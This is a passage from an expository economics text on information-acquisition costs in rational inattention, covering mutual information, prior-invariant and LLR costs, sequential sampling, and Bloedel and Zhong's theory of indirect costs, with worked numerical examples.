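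Denti and colleagues instead define the cost on the experiment. They assume only that, whatever the buyer believes, an uninformative experiment is free and any other experiment has a positive cost. Three conclusions then hold in every equilibrium, with no assumption that anyone makes mistakes.

Trade must sometimes fail. If the buyer always ended up accepting, they would do better to accept without reading. The seller would then notice that the price no longer affected the chance of a sale and would ask for 6, which no buyer would accept without reading.

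If trade ever happens, the buyer must gain from it on average. Otherwise the buyer would refuse every offer to save the cost of reading, and the seller would again face a buyer whose answer didn't depend on the price.

The seller must therefore sometimes ask for less than 3. They must also sometimes ask for 6, because a buyer who knew that the price never exceeded 3 would accept without reading it. Under Ravid's remedy, the seller never randomizes the price when both sides know the value of the good.

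One cost that fits these assumptions is k times the mutual information that the experiment would have if the three prices were equally likely. Let σ(t) be the probability that the seller really asks for t, and b(t) the probability that the buyer accepts t. The buyer's problem is then the ordinary one from Matějka and McKay, with equally likely prices and with each payoff 3 − t multiplied by 3σ(t). So the logit rule applies, and the log odds of accepting t are

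ln[b(t)/(1 − b(t))] = ln[b(3)/(1 − b(3))] + 3σ(t)(3 − t)/k,

where b(3) equals the plain average of the three acceptance probabilities.

The seller charges both 2 and 6, so the two prices must earn the same, which gives 2b(2) = 6b(6). Together with the condition on the average, this means 3b(3) has the same value. One solution is an acceptance probability of 0.6 at a price of 2, 0.4 at 3 and 0.2 at 6, which earns the seller 1.2 at each price. With k = 1, the logit rule then gives σ(2) = (ln 2.25)/3 = 0.270 and σ(6) = (ln 2.667)/9 = 0.109, so σ(3) = 0.621. Trade happens 43 per cent of the time. The buyer gains 0.097 from trade on average, spends 0.058 on reading and keeps 0.039.

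With k = 1, other equilibria give the seller anything up to about 1.92, and some have no trade. If k exceeds about 4.7, reading isn't worth its cost and trade never happens. So a cost on experiments removes the equilibria that depend on free reading, but multiple equilibria remain. The three general conclusions also hold if the buyer can read in several stages.

A cost that does not depend on the prior has the further advantage of making the model an ordinary game. With mutual information, the buyer's payoff depends directly and nonlinearly on their belief about the seller's strategy, which takes the model outside standard game theory.

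### Fixing the prior

The solved example evaluates the cost as though the prior were a fixed reference belief, whatever the decision maker really believes. Gentzkow and Kamenica introduced this method for the drug trial, and Denti and colleagues show that it turns any cost on beliefs into one that comes from experiments. With a reference belief of 1/2, the experiment in the running example costs 0.102 at every prior.

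Gentzkow and Kamenica wanted a cost of this kind that would still allow concavification. This is difficult because the benefit depends on the actual posterior, while the cost depends on the posterior that someone with the reference belief would have reached. But anyone who knows both priors can calculate one posterior from the other without knowing the signal, so each actual posterior still has its own cost. The modeller can subtract that cost from the payoff and look for the highest chord as before. The resulting cost is posterior-separable but not UPS.

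Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction from a judge who starts with a probability of guilt of 0.3 and convicts at 0.5 or above. If investigations are free, the best one leaves the judge either certain of innocence or at exactly 0.5, and the judge convicts 60 per cent of the time. If an investigation costs 2 per nat, measured from a reference belief of 1/2, proving innocence is too expensive, so the judge ends up at 0.15 or 0.5 and convicts 43 per cent of the time. At 10 per nat, the prosecutor doesn't investigate.

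The weakness of the device is that nothing in the trial determines the reference belief, so the modeller has to choose it. At a reference belief of 0.9, the running experiment costs 0.043 instead of 0.102, and it costs more than its mirror image instead of the same amount. A rule such as "treat all states as equally likely" doesn't help much, since it depends on how the modeller lists the states. If the modeller splits state 2 into 2a and 2b according to the weather in a distant town, the reference probability of state 1 becomes 1/3 and the cost falls to 0.087. The split doesn't change mutual information at the actual prior, as the theorem on merging states requires.

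One way to avoid choosing a prior is to take the highest cost over all priors, which Denti and colleagues also consider. For mutual information, this is the experiment's channel capacity, which Sims used as a limit on attention. The running experiment reaches capacity at a prior of 0.538 on state 1, where its mutual information is 0.1023, compared with 0.1017 at a prior of 1/2. Capacity doesn't depend on the prior, and splitting a state leaves it unchanged.

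Both solutions also keep mutual information's upper bound on cost, which fits physical experiments badly. Let state 1 mean that 90 per cent of customers like a new product and state 2 that half do, so that the running experiment is asking one random customer. At a reference belief of 1/2, asking one customer costs 0.102 and asking two costs 0.186. However many customers the firm asks, the cost never exceeds 0.693, the entropy of the reference belief. A survey of a million people would therefore cost less than seven times as much as one interview. Capacity has the same upper bound.

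### Constant marginal cost

In *The Cost of Information* (2019, published in a journal in 2023), Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz propose constant marginal cost as the natural benchmark for information, as it is for ordinary goods. They define the cost directly on experiments, so their four axioms involve no prior.

Under the equivalence axiom, two experiments that are equally informative in the Blackwell order cost the same. Labels and irrelevant coin tosses therefore don't affect the cost, which depends only on how the likelihood ratios are distributed in each state. The four axioms together imply that more informative experiments cost more, but this one alone does not.

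Additivity requires that two conditionally independent experiments together cost the sum of their separate costs, so calling 100 customers costs ten times as much as calling 10. This axiom rules out mutual information at any fixed reference belief, and any other cost with an upper bound. It also implies that an uninformative experiment costs zero, because running it twice is equivalent to running it once and must also cost twice as much.

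Linearity in the chance of success requires that an experiment that works with probability α, and otherwise produces a blank, cost α times as much as the original. Additivity over independent experiments would, on its own, also allow other formulas, such as −ln Σ √(P₁(s)P₂(s)), which gives 0.1116 for the running example. If the experiment works only half the time, this formula gives 0.0542. A person could then repeat the unreliable version until it worked, which takes two attempts on average, at an expected cost of 0.1085 instead of 0.1116. The linearity axiom rules out such savings.

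**Continuity.** Experiments whose log-likelihood ratios have similar distributions, with similar averages, variances and higher moments, have similar costs. This one is technical.

The theorem is that a cost satisfies all four axioms exactly when it has the form

C(P) = Σ β_ij D(P_i‖P_j),

where the sum is over ordered pairs of different states and the coefficients β_ij are non-negative numbers that the cost determines uniquely. This is the log-likelihood-ratio (LLR) cost. It is easy to see why the formula satisfies additivity and linearity, since KL divergences add up over independent experiments and a blank contributes nothing to them. The harder part of the theorem is that nothing else satisfies all four.

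With both coefficients equal to 1, the running experiment costs 0.368 + 0.511 = 0.879, at every prior. Two customers cost 1.758 and a thousand cost 879. (The level has no meaning in comparison with 0.102, since the coefficients set the unit.) In terms of beliefs, the cost is posterior-separable, with a convex function that contains the prior:

ψ(p) = Σ β_ij [p(i)/π(i)] ln[p(i)/p(j)],

minus its value at the prior. The division by π(i) cancels the effect of the prior on how often each posterior occurs. Replacing every β_ij by β_ij π(i) removes the division and gives the total information cost, which is UPS but no longer prior-invariant.

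Each coefficient is the marginal cost of stronger evidence against state j when state i is true. Pomatto and colleagues give the example of a doctor who must distinguish two viral infections and a bacterial one. If the two viruses are harder to tell apart, the coefficients for that pair are larger. The LLR cost therefore also addresses the complaint about similar states, but the modeller needs a coefficient for every ordered pair of states, which means 90 coefficients for ten states.

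For states that are numbers, such as a temperature, Pomatto and colleagues reduce the coefficients to a single constant. They assume that the difficulty of telling two values apart depends only on the distance between them, and that a measurement with a standard normal error costs the same whatever values are possible. For a fixed number of states, the coefficient for states i and j must then be proportional to 1/(i − j)². The cost of a measurement with normal error is therefore proportional to its precision, the inverse of its variance. Economists had often assumed this without a wider theory.

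Pomatto and colleagues point out that constant marginal cost fits poorly when fixed costs are large, as when a laboratory has to be built before the first test. Conclusive evidence is also a problem. Suppose an urn contains red and white balls in state 1 and only white ones in state 2. Drawing one ball can rule out state 2, so D(P₁‖P₂) is infinite, and so is the LLR cost if its coefficient is positive, even though drawing a ball costs little. Pomatto and colleagues exclude such experiments from their theory, so it doesn't cover some cheap, ordinary ways of learning.

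### When the cost is the effort of reading

Bloedel and Zhong reply that the objection assumes learning in one step. When a person learns in stages, the total cost depends on the prior even if the cost of each step does not. An older reply accepts the objection for experiments but not for attention. Pomatto and colleagues take this view of their own work, which is meant to describe what a newspaper spends on finding out the news. They leave readers' effort to the theory of rational inattention.

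A reader's information cost can reasonably depend on the prior. Shannon's coding theory makes this precise, because an efficient code uses short messages for likely events. The drug-trial case isn't an objection to such a cost, which was never meant to measure the expense of a trial.

Denti and colleagues answer that a cost on experiments can also describe reading. When someone reads a report on a test for oil, the state is the content of the report, not whether there is oil, and the experiment is a level of attention with a psychological cost. They accept that only evidence can show which description suits which activity.

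Their bargaining game makes the choice harder than the division into producing and processing suggests, because the buyer is mostly a reader. A buyer who feels sure of the price may well read the contract faster, and mutual information captures this. But to catch an unexpected clause, the buyer has to read the clauses before knowing whether there is anything to catch, and mutual information gets the cost of that effort wrong.

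## Costs derived from sequential learning, 1945 to 2025

Someone who reads a contract clause by clause can stop early, so their total effort can depend on their prior beliefs even if each clause takes the same effort to read. To find such a reader's overall cost function, economists returned to a statistical problem much older than rational inattention.

### When to stop sampling

In 1945 Wald considered a tester who wants to know which of two hypotheses is true. The tester draws observations one at a time, each at the same cost, and after every draw either stops and decides or draws another. In the running example, a firm might ask customers one by one whether they like a new product. Each "yes" multiplies the odds of state 1 by 1.8, each "no" by 0.2, and the firm stops once the odds pass an upper or a lower limit.

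The freedom to stop can change which source of information is better. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (Li and Liu, 2026) compares two ways of buying labels for an item that belongs to one of two equally likely classes. A label from a crowd is right 75 per cent of the time. A label from the expert pool is blank nine times out of ten, and otherwise right 99.9 per cent of the time. A buyer who must take exactly twenty labels has an error rate of 0.9 per cent with the crowd and 6.1 per cent with the expert pool, because there is a 12 per cent chance that all twenty expert-pool labels are blank and the buyer has to guess.

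A buyer who can stop at any time and takes twenty labels on average does better with the experts. Buying crowd labels until one class leads by about ten leaves an error rate of 0.0017 per cent, while buying expert labels until one class leads by about two leaves 0.0005 per cent. After a run of blanks, the buyer just buys more labels. The comparison therefore depends on how fast evidence builds up on average, which is the KL divergence of a single label, 0.549 nats for the crowd and 0.689 for the experts.

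### The cost of watching a needle

*The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information* (Morris and Strack, 2019) replaced Wald's separate draws with a continuous signal. The signal can be pictured as a needle that drifts upwards at speed 1 in state 1 and downwards at speed 1 in state 2, while random noise with variance σ² per unit of time shakes it. Its path is a diffusion. The person watches the needle and can stop at any time.

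Each unit that the needle moves changes the log odds of state 1 by 2/σ². A small change in the log odds changes the belief p by p(1 − p) times as much. The variance of the belief therefore builds up at the rate

v(p) = 4p²(1 − p)²/σ²,

which is highest at p = 1/2 and close to zero near certainty. On average the belief neither rises nor falls, since it already takes account of everything seen so far.

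With two states, stopping rules can produce every posterior distribution whose mean is the prior. To reproduce the running experiment at a prior of 1/2, the person watches until the belief reaches either 0.643 or 0.167. Because the belief has no average drift, it reaches 0.643 first with probability 0.7, which is the probability of signal s.

Distributions with more than two beliefs need several stages. Suppose the target is 0.1 with probability 1/4, 0.5 with probability 1/2 and 0.9 with probability 1/4. The person can watch until the belief reaches 0.1 or 0.633, stop if it is 0.1, and otherwise continue until it reaches 0.5 or 0.9. Any belief except certainty can be reached this way. Certainty would take for ever because the odds would have to become infinite.

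Now let watching cost c(p) per unit of time when the current belief is p. Over a very short time dt, the belief moves up or down by a small amount h with equal probability, where h² = v(p)dt. For any smooth function φ, the average of φ(p + h) and φ(p − h) exceeds φ(p) by about ½φ″(p)h². So φ rises on average at the rate ½φ″(p)v(p). (Itô's lemma is the exact version of this calculation.) If we choose φ so that

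½ φ″(p) v(p) = c(p),

then φ rises on average exactly as fast as the bill for watching. When the person stops, the expected total bill is the average of φ over the final beliefs minus φ at the prior. This is the formula for a UPS cost, and φ is convex because c is positive.

The cost therefore depends only on the final beliefs and their probabilities, not on the route. In the example with three final beliefs, the person could instead toss a coin, learn nothing on heads, and on tails watch until the belief reaches 0.1 or 0.9. If φ is minus the entropy, this costs half of 0.368, or 0.184. The two-stage plan costs 0.119 for the first stage and 0.087 for the second, which it reaches with probability 3/4, so its expected cost is also 0.184.

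The equation can also be solved for the flow cost that produces a given twice differentiable potential. For mutual information, φ″(p) is 1/[p(1 − p)], so c(p) = 2p(1 − p)/σ². With σ = 1, the flow cost per unit of time is 0.5 at a belief of 1/2, 0.18 at 0.9 and about 0.02 at 0.99. So mutual information fits someone who finds looking easier as they become surer. Morris and Strack think this suits some kinds of mental effort but seems less natural for physical investigation. If the flow cost is constant, as Wald assumed, the potential is instead the Wald cost.

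The theorem also connects stopping problems with the highest chord. In the matching problem with λ = 0.5, the chord runs from 0.119 to 0.881, and a person who watches a needle at the equivalent flow cost stops when the belief reaches either end. The person can follow this plan without committing to it in advance, because continuing is still best at every belief in between. Morris and Strack point out that the same holds for an investigator who publishes every finding to sway someone else.

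Later work uses the theorem to avoid modelling the dynamics. *Attention and Social Learning* (2026) relies on it to treat the expected cost of waiting for information as posterior-separable, in a model where people also receive an outside signal. Under some conditions on the potential, a person either gathers a signal more accurate than the outside one and follows it, or gathers nothing and follows the outside one.

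### More than two states

With more states the needle has a different speed in each, and stopping rules can no longer produce every posterior distribution. Suppose the candidate from the earlier example is left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning with equal probability, the needle's speed is −1, 0 or 1 accordingly, and σ = 1. After watching for a time t, the beliefs satisfy

p(l) p(r) / p(c)² = e^(−t),

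wherever the needle is. The ratio starts at 1 and can only fall. Someone who has ruled out most of the centre without learning more might hold the beliefs (0.45, 0.1, 0.45), for which the ratio is about 20. No amount of watching leads there. If the needle stays near zero, the centre becomes more likely, and if it moves away, one side gains on the other.

The general reason is that the posterior depends on only two numbers, the needle's position and the time elapsed, while a belief over four states takes three. Morris and Strack use a 1971 theorem by Hermann Rost to describe exactly which posterior distributions are feasible. Roughly, a distribution is feasible when a belief that starts from it and keeps moving spends, on average, no more time in any region than a belief that starts from the prior.

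For the distributions that remain, the expected cost still depends only on the end points, provided a potential solves the equation with more variables. Entropy is again an example. Its flow cost is the variance of the needle's speed, given current beliefs, divided by 2σ². States with very different speeds take little time to tell apart, but each moment of watching costs more. These two effects cancel, so a cost that treats all states symmetrically can arise from a signal that doesn't.

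The needle's limits come partly from the rule that the person must use everything they see. Someone allowed to discard information can watch until they are nearly sure which of the three states holds, then record only whether it is the centrist one. Li and Liu allow this and prove that, for any finite number of states, stopping one source can exactly reproduce any experiment that comes from stopping another. But the cost then includes evidence the person discards, so the final beliefs alone no longer determine it through Morris and Strack's formula.

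### Choosing what to look at

Hébert and Woodford (2017), in *Rational Inattention and Sequential Information Sampling*, let the person decide at every moment what to look at as well as when to stop. They start from experiments that each reveal very little, and increase the number of experiments per unit of time without limit. In the limit, the person controls the direction and speed at which beliefs diffuse, but can acquire at most an amount χ of information per unit of time. Delay costs κ per unit of time.

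The person always learns at full speed. Hébert and Woodford's appendix to *Rational Inattention with Sequential Information Sampling* shows that someone with spare capacity could move their beliefs *a* times as far in each instant (*a* > 1), which would multiply the expected gain per unit of time by *a*² without changing the cost of delay per unit of time.

If the measure of information comes from a potential φ, full speed means that φ rises on average by χ per unit of time. The expected time to reach a posterior distribution is the expected rise in φ divided by χ. The expected cost of delay is κ times that time, which is again a UPS cost, with λ = κ/χ. If there are at least as many states as actions, the person chooses each action in each state as often as someone who solves the one-step problem with this cost.

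Mutual information and the neighbourhood-based costs are among the costs that can arise in this way. The argument also avoids a weakness in the original case for mutual information, which required a person to handle many independent problems as one block. It applies even to a single decision, as long as learning consists of many tiny steps.

The two models show that some kinds of gradual learning lead to UPS costs. But each model either allows only gradual learning or includes a cost that makes it attractive, so they leave open what happens when someone can learn in steps of any size.

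### Direct and indirect costs

Zhong took up this general problem in the 2020 version of his paper, as did Bloedel and Zhong later. The statements and proofs described below follow Bloedel and Zhong's 2021 version. Their November 2025 revision keeps the same framework and adds that modellers can often calculate the resulting costs from the underlying ones.

They begin with a direct cost, the cost of running one experiment in one step from a given belief. It may depend on the prior or not, and the main restrictions are that uninformative experiments are free, equally informative ones cost the same, and small changes in the posteriors have small effects on the cost. The person wants the information in some target experiment and can obtain it through any finite sequence of steps, choosing each step in the light of earlier signals. Between steps, and at the end, they can discard information for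 nothing. What they finally keep must be exactly as informative as the target, so Bloedel and Zhong call the plan a sequential replication. If P_t is the experiment at step t and p_t the belief at that point, the indirect cost is

C*(P | π) = the lowest possible expected value of Σ C(P_t | p_t),

where the minimum is over all replications of P. (If no plan attains it, the indirect cost is the limit that the best plans approach.)

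Suppose learning at one sitting gets harder the more a person learns, so that the direct cost is I + 10I², where I is mutual information in nats. The running experiment at a prior of 1/2 has I = 0.102 and a direct cost of 0.205. The person could instead use a version that works half the time and otherwise produces a blank, repeating it until it works. Each attempt costs 0.077, and they need two on average, for an expected total of 0.154. With a version that works one time in ten, the expected total is 0.112, and it approaches 0.102 as the chance of success shrinks. No plan does better, because every step costs at least its mutual information and the mutual information of the steps adds up to at least that of the target, so the indirect cost equals mutual information.

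Free disposal lets a person ignore part of what an experiment reveals. This matters when direct costs aren't Blackwell monotone, because a more informative experiment can then cost less than a less informative one. It also matters when learning something unneeded lowers the cost of a later step, as greater certainty can under mutual information.

### Two steps against one

Which functions can be indirect costs? A cost is sequential learning-proof if no two-step plan, with or without disposal, obtains an experiment for less than its cost in one step. Bloedel and Zhong prove that the indirect costs are exactly the sequential learning-proof ones. They also prove that these are exactly the costs that are Blackwell monotone and satisfy

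C(P | π) ≤ C(P′ | π) + Σ Q′(s) C(P″_s | p_s)

whenever running P′ first, and then P″_s after signal s, gives the same information as P. Here Q′(s) is the probability of s and p_s the belief after it. Zhong calls this inequality subadditivity.

For one direction of the proof, suppose a cost has the two properties, and take any plan of several steps. Wherever the person learns something and then discards part of it, learning only the part they keep costs no more, by monotonicity. Two successive steps can then be combined into one, which costs no more, by the inequality. Repeating this leaves a single step that costs no more than the original plan, so splitting the learning into steps saved nothing.

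Conversely, suppose C* is the indirect cost of some direct cost. C* is monotone because anyone who can obtain an experiment can discard information to get a less informative one. It satisfies the inequality because the lowest-cost plan for P′, followed by the lowest-cost plan for each P″_s, is a plan for P.

Some plausible formulas fail the test, including the posterior-separable cost that equals the share of prior entropy removed. Under this formula, learning the state for certain costs 1 from every uncertain belief. But someone with a prior of 0.9 on state 1 can first run an experiment that confirms state 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves the belief to 1/2. This removes 57.4 per cent of the entropy, so it costs 0.574. Learning the rest costs 1 and is necessary only one time in five, so the expected total is 0.774, which is less than the cost of learning the state in one step.

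The inequality also implies that an experiment αP, which works like P with probability α and otherwise produces a blank, costs exactly α times as much as P. It costs at most that much because the person could simply run P with probability α. To see that it costs at least that much, note that running αP and then, if it fails, P replicates P. So C(P) ≤ C(αP) + (1 − α)C(P), which rearranges to C(αP) ≥ αC(P). Pomatto and colleagues assumed this proportionality as an axiom, whereas here it follows from cost minimisation. It rules out Csaba's α-mutual information with α = 1/2, under which learning whether the candidate is right-leaning costs 0.588 in one step but only 0.502 by repeating a version that works half the time.

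Under mild conditions, no useful prior-invariant cost passes the test either, although a prior-invariant direct cost can generate an indirect cost that depends on the prior. Mutual information and all other UPS costs pass because they satisfy the inequality with equality.

### Why smooth indirect costs are UPS

The inequality allows two steps to cost more than one, but under a UPS cost they must cost the same. Surprisingly, the two classes coincide among smooth functions. Bloedel and Zhong's second theorem states that an indirect cost is "regular" if and only if it is a UPS cost with a twice continuously differentiable potential.

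Regularity has two parts. First, when an experiment has only a small chance of producing an informative result, its cost must be approximately a sum of separate costs for the posteriors it can lead to. Because of the proportionality just described, an indirect cost with this property is posterior-separable. Second, the cost D(q|p) of reaching belief q from prior p must change smoothly with p.

With two states, the argument is short. Take a distribution of beliefs q with mean m, and some other belief r. A person with prior p, very close to m, wants to end at r with a small probability ε and otherwise at one of the beliefs q. They can do this in one step. Alternatively they can first learn only whether they will end at r, which moves them to r or to m, and then complete the plan from m. The price of reaching r is the same in both plans, and the tiny move from p to m costs a negligible amount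 compared with ε. So the inequality requires that, apart from negligible terms,

average of D(q|p) ≤ average of D(q|m).

The prior p lies on the same side of m as r, and r can be on either side. If the average price rose as the prior moved away from m in one direction, the inequality would fail there. If the average price fell in that direction, smoothness would make it rise in the other, and the inequality would fail on that side. The slope of the average price must therefore be zero at m.

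This holds for every distribution of q with mean m. The only functions of q whose average is zero for all such distributions are multiples of q − m, so the slope of D(q|m) in m is −k(m)(q − m) for some number k(m). Since staying put is free, D(q|q) = 0, and integrating gives

D(q|p) = ∫ k(x)(q − x) dx, from p to q.

Let φ be a function whose second derivative is k. Integration by parts turns the right-hand side into φ(q) − φ(p) − φ′(p)(q − p). The last term disappears when we average over posteriors with mean p, which leaves the UPS formula. With more states, k is a matrix, and we must also show that it consists of the second derivatives of a single function.

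Smoothness matters a great deal here, because an indirect cost without it need not be UPS. One example is the average distance between posterior and prior. With two states, this is the average of |q − p|, where p is the prior probability of one state and q is its posterior probability. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so going from p to q by way of another belief is never shorter than going directly. The cost is also monotone, so it is sequential learning-proof. The experiment used as the running example costs 0.2 at a prior of 1/2. Getting the information from two independent runs of it costs 0.28 in one step but 0.362 if the runs are done one after the other. Under a UPS cost, the two figures would be equal.

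When moving a belief from p to q costs |q − p|, learning in steps costs more than learning at once, because a belief that moves back and forth covers extra distance. The difference grows as the steps get smaller. A belief that follows a diffusion covers an infinite distance, so someone with this cost would never learn that way and would always learn at once. The cost |q − p| has a kink at q = p, like the costs that violate de Oliveira and Mensch's axioms.

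Other exceptions come from taking the larger of two indirect costs for each experiment. The result is also an indirect cost, but it is usually not even posterior-separable. Every UPS cost is both an indirect cost and a member of the wider family that Bloedel and colleagues define by minimising an average divergence. They leave open the full relationship between indirect costs and this family.

### Small steps and large ones

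The theorem requires the indirect cost to be smooth. The person's minimisation produces that function, and it may not be smooth even when the direct cost is. So economists' usual assumption of smooth functions doesn't by itself make UPS costs nearly unavoidable.

Bloedel and Zhong's third theorem therefore starts from the direct cost. Suppose that experiments which barely move the belief away from p have a direct cost of about ½k(p) times the variance of the posterior. With two states, let φ be a function whose second derivative is k. By the argument with the needle, learning through a long series of tiny steps costs the average of φ over the final beliefs minus φ at the prior. Under some technical conditions, the indirect cost is UPS if and only if

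C(P | π) ≥ Σ μ(p)φ(p) − φ(π)

for every experiment P and every prior π, where μ is the posterior distribution that P induces. In words, tiny steps are never dearer than learning at once. The indirect cost then has φ as its potential.

If the condition holds, a person can replace every large step in a plan with a series of tiny ones at no extra cost. All tiny-step plans that replicate the same experiment cost the same, so the total depends only on the beliefs at the start and end. The proof of the converse is newer. Any plan for an experiment that barely moves beliefs consists of steps that also barely move them, apart from information that the person later discards. Bloedel and Zhong bound this discarded information and show that minimising over plans can't change the cost of tiny experiments. A UPS indirect cost must therefore have φ as its potential. Since an indirect cost is never above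 the direct cost, the inequality follows.

Two direct costs show how the condition can hold or fail. Both agree with mutual information for tiny experiments, so learning in tiny steps costs exactly the mutual information under either one. The first assigns each posterior a cost of D + D², where D is its KL divergence from the prior. The second is half the share of the prior variance that the experiment removes, so learning the state for certain costs 0.5 from any uncertain belief. The table shows both costs for the running experiment.

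| Direct cost | Prior on state 1 | In one step | In tiny steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| D + D² | 0.5 | 0.121 | 0.102 |
| D + D² | 0.9 | 0.051 | 0.043 |
| Half the share of variance removed | 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| Half the share of variance removed | 0.9 | 0.060 | 0.043 |

Both direct costs are smooth. The first, D + D², is never below D, so the condition holds everywhere and the indirect cost is mutual information. Under the second, tiny steps cost less than one large step at a prior of 0.9, but one large step costs less at 1/2. The indirect cost at 1/2 is therefore at most 0.095. If the indirect cost were uniformly posterior separable (UPS), it would have to be mutual information, which is 0.102 at that prior, so it isn't UPS.

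With three or more states, the condition also requires that a single function φ generate the costs of tiny steps in all directions. Otherwise two gradual routes to the same posteriors can have different costs, and the person will prefer the less costly one. With two states, beliefs move along a line, so this problem can't arise and Morris and Strack's theorem holds for any flow cost. Prior-invariant direct costs violate the requirement when there are three or more states.

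The theorem partly answers Denti and colleagues' objection that it is circular to derive a UPS cost from steps that already have that cost. Within the smooth class it covers, the theorem identifies every direct cost that leads to a given UPS cost. For mutual information, these are the monotone direct costs that are never below mutual information and agree with it for tiny experiments. A modeller who assumes a mutual information cost therefore doesn't have to believe that each step of learning has that cost.

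But the modeller must believe that learning in bulk never saves anything. This seems reasonable for someone who glances repeatedly at a screen, though much less so for a clinical trial, where each round needs its own approvals, staff and patients. The condition still holds when there are limits on how freely the person can plan. As long as they can always learn in one step and their minimised cost is UPS, learning in tiny steps can't cost more than learning in large ones.

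### Adding up costs when time is free

All three theorems assume that the total cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its steps. This rules out a reader who tires, so that the tenth page takes more effort than the first, unless their belief happens to track their fatigue. Bloedel and Zhong argue that without an assumption of this kind, the theory would predict very little about indirect costs.

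They also assume, as Bloedel and Zhong put it in their August 2021 summary, that there is no explicit cost of delay. This assumption matters in the example of the person who repeats an unreliable experiment. A version that works one time in ten cuts the cost from 0.205 to 0.112, but it takes ten rounds on average, and getting closer to 0.102 takes many more. The delay does no harm if each round lasts a fraction of a second. Bloedel and Zhong have in mind perception experiments that last seconds and shoppers who compare products for a few minutes, although they also defend the theory more broadly as an idealised case without frictions. A drug company that loses months of sales with every extra round would not repeat an unreliable experiment like this.

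Some costs of delay leave the UPS form intact. In Hébert and Woodford's model, delay has a constant cost per unit of time. Because the person always learns at the maximum speed, time is proportional to information, so the cost of delay can be written as a cost of information. Impatience has a different effect in *Optimal Dynamic Information Acquisition* (Zhong 2022), where a person discounts later payoffs and faster learning is disproportionately costly. The best plan is to wait for a signal that may arrive at any moment and that moves the person's belief far enough to act on at once. Until the signal arrives, the belief changes smoothly and predictably rather than following a diffusion.

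## What a prior-invariant technology generates: the Wald cost

A polling firm charges the same price per interview whatever its client believes, so the direct cost of interviewing is prior-invariant. Bloedel and Zhong call an indirect cost sequentially prior-invariant if some prior-invariant direct cost generates it. Only the cost of each step has to be invariant, and the expected total can still change with the prior.

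A UPS cost with this origin would answer the drug-trial objection, and economists could still solve problems by finding the highest chord. If the direct cost is smooth, the Wald cost is the only such UPS cost with two states, up to the choice of unit. No such cost exists with three or more states.

### Why the total varies with the prior

In the running example, suppose a firm pays c for each customer it interviews, and interviews a second customer only if the first says "yes" (signal s). The first customer says "yes" with probability 0.7 at a prior of 1/2 and 0.86 at a prior of 0.9, so the expected cost is 1.7c at the first prior and 1.86c at the second, although the price per interview is the same.

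This plan also shows why an indirect cost with constant marginal cost can't be prior-invariant. Let E be the experiment that the plan amounts to, and Q the probability that the first customer says "yes". Splitting an experiment into steps can't lower an indirect cost, so E costs at most c + Qc. Now suppose the firm runs E and then interviews a second customer if the first said "no". It has then interviewed two customers in every case, which costs 2c under constant marginal cost, so 2c is at most the cost of E plus (1 − Q)c. The cost of E is therefore exactly c + Qc, which changes with the prior unless c is zero.

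Bloedel and Zhong prove a proposition to this effect, and two families of costs fail because of it. One is the LLR cost of Pomatto and colleagues, which is prior-invariant and has constant marginal cost. With both coefficients equal to 1, an interview costs 0.879 and E costs 1.466 in one step, at every prior. At a prior of 0.1, where "yes" has probability 0.54, running E in two steps costs 1.354 on average. The LLR cost can therefore serve as a direct cost but not as an indirect one.

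The other family is the UPS costs. If one of them were prior-invariant, two interviews in succession would cost 2c, and so would two interviews at once, because a UPS cost is the same in one step as in two. Marginal cost would then be constant, and the cost would have to be zero. The argument from near-certain priors applied only to bounded UPS costs, while this one also covers those that make certainty infinitely costly.

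Another part of the proposition covers costs that are finite for every experiment, including those that rule out states. Let R be the cost of learning whether a candidate is left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and K the cost of learning only whether the candidate is right-leaning. Someone can learn the full answer by first checking whether the candidate is right-leaning and, if not, running the full experiment. So R is at most K + (1 − π(r))R, where π(r) is the prior probability that the candidate is right-leaning. If neither R nor K depends on the prior, we can let π(r) approach 1, which gives R ≤ K. R is also at least K, because the full answer is more informative, so R = K.

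A prior-invariant indirect cost of this kind must therefore be the same for every error-free way of sorting the states into groups. The channel capacity of an experiment violates this condition, since it is 0.693 nats for learning whether the candidate is right-leaning and 1.099 nats for learning the exact platform.

Bloedel and Zhong conjectured in 2021 that these extra conditions are unnecessary, so that every prior-invariant indirect cost is zero. That goes too far. Suppose the only way to learn anything is to pay 1 to an informant who names the state. To reproduce an experiment P, a person consults the informant as rarely as possible and otherwise picks a signal at random. The lowest probability of a consultation is

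1 − Σ min P(s|θ),

where the minimum is over states and the sum over signals. For the running experiment this is 1 − (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.4, at every prior.

Splitting an experiment into two steps never lowers this cost. Let m(s) be the smallest probability of signal s in any state at the first step, and C_s the cost of the second step after s. The combined cost is at most 1 − Σ m(s) + Σ m(s)C_s. Since m(s) can't exceed the overall probability of s, this bound is at most the expected cost of the two steps. The formula is thus a nonzero prior-invariant indirect cost. It is of little use, because it assigns a cost of 1 to every error-free sorting of the states, as the proposition requires.

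### A fixed price for tiny experiments

The total cost has to vary with the prior, and we want to know how it varies when each step has a fixed cost. We showed in the previous section that a UPS indirect cost must agree with the direct cost on experiments that barely move beliefs, so we need to find how much such an experiment moves beliefs at each prior.

Suppose an experiment produces signal s with probability 0.51 in state 1 and 0.49 in state 2. At a prior of 1/2 on state 1, the posterior is 0.51 after s and 0.49 otherwise, with a variance of 0.0001. At a prior of 0.9, the posterior is about 0.9035 or 0.8963, with a variance of about 0.000013. The experiment costs the same at both priors, but it moves a confident person's belief much less.

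In general, Bayes' rule gives a change in belief of

p(1 − p)[P₁(s) − P₂(s)]/Q(s)

after signal s, where p is the prior on state 1 and Q(s) the overall probability of the signal. Define the strength of the experiment as

J = Σ [P₁(s) − P₂(s)]²/Q(s).

Squaring the change in belief and averaging over signals gives a variance of p²(1 − p)²J. When the signal probabilities are nearly the same in both states, Q(s) hardly depends on the prior, so J depends almost entirely on the experiment. In the example, J is 0.0016.

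If the direct cost is smooth, the cost of a tiny experiment is approximately quadratic in the differences P₁(s) − P₂(s). Using a coin toss to split one signal into two equivalent ones can't change the cost, so the quadratic approximation must be a multiple of J. We write it as ½αJ, where α is constant because the direct cost is prior-invariant.

The other side of the comparison is the UPS cost with potential φ. For a tiny experiment it is ½φ″(p) times the variance, or ½φ″(p)p²(1 − p)²J. Setting the two equal gives

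φ″(p) = α/[p²(1 − p)²].

Integrating twice gives

φ(p) = α(2p − 1) ln[p/(1 − p)].

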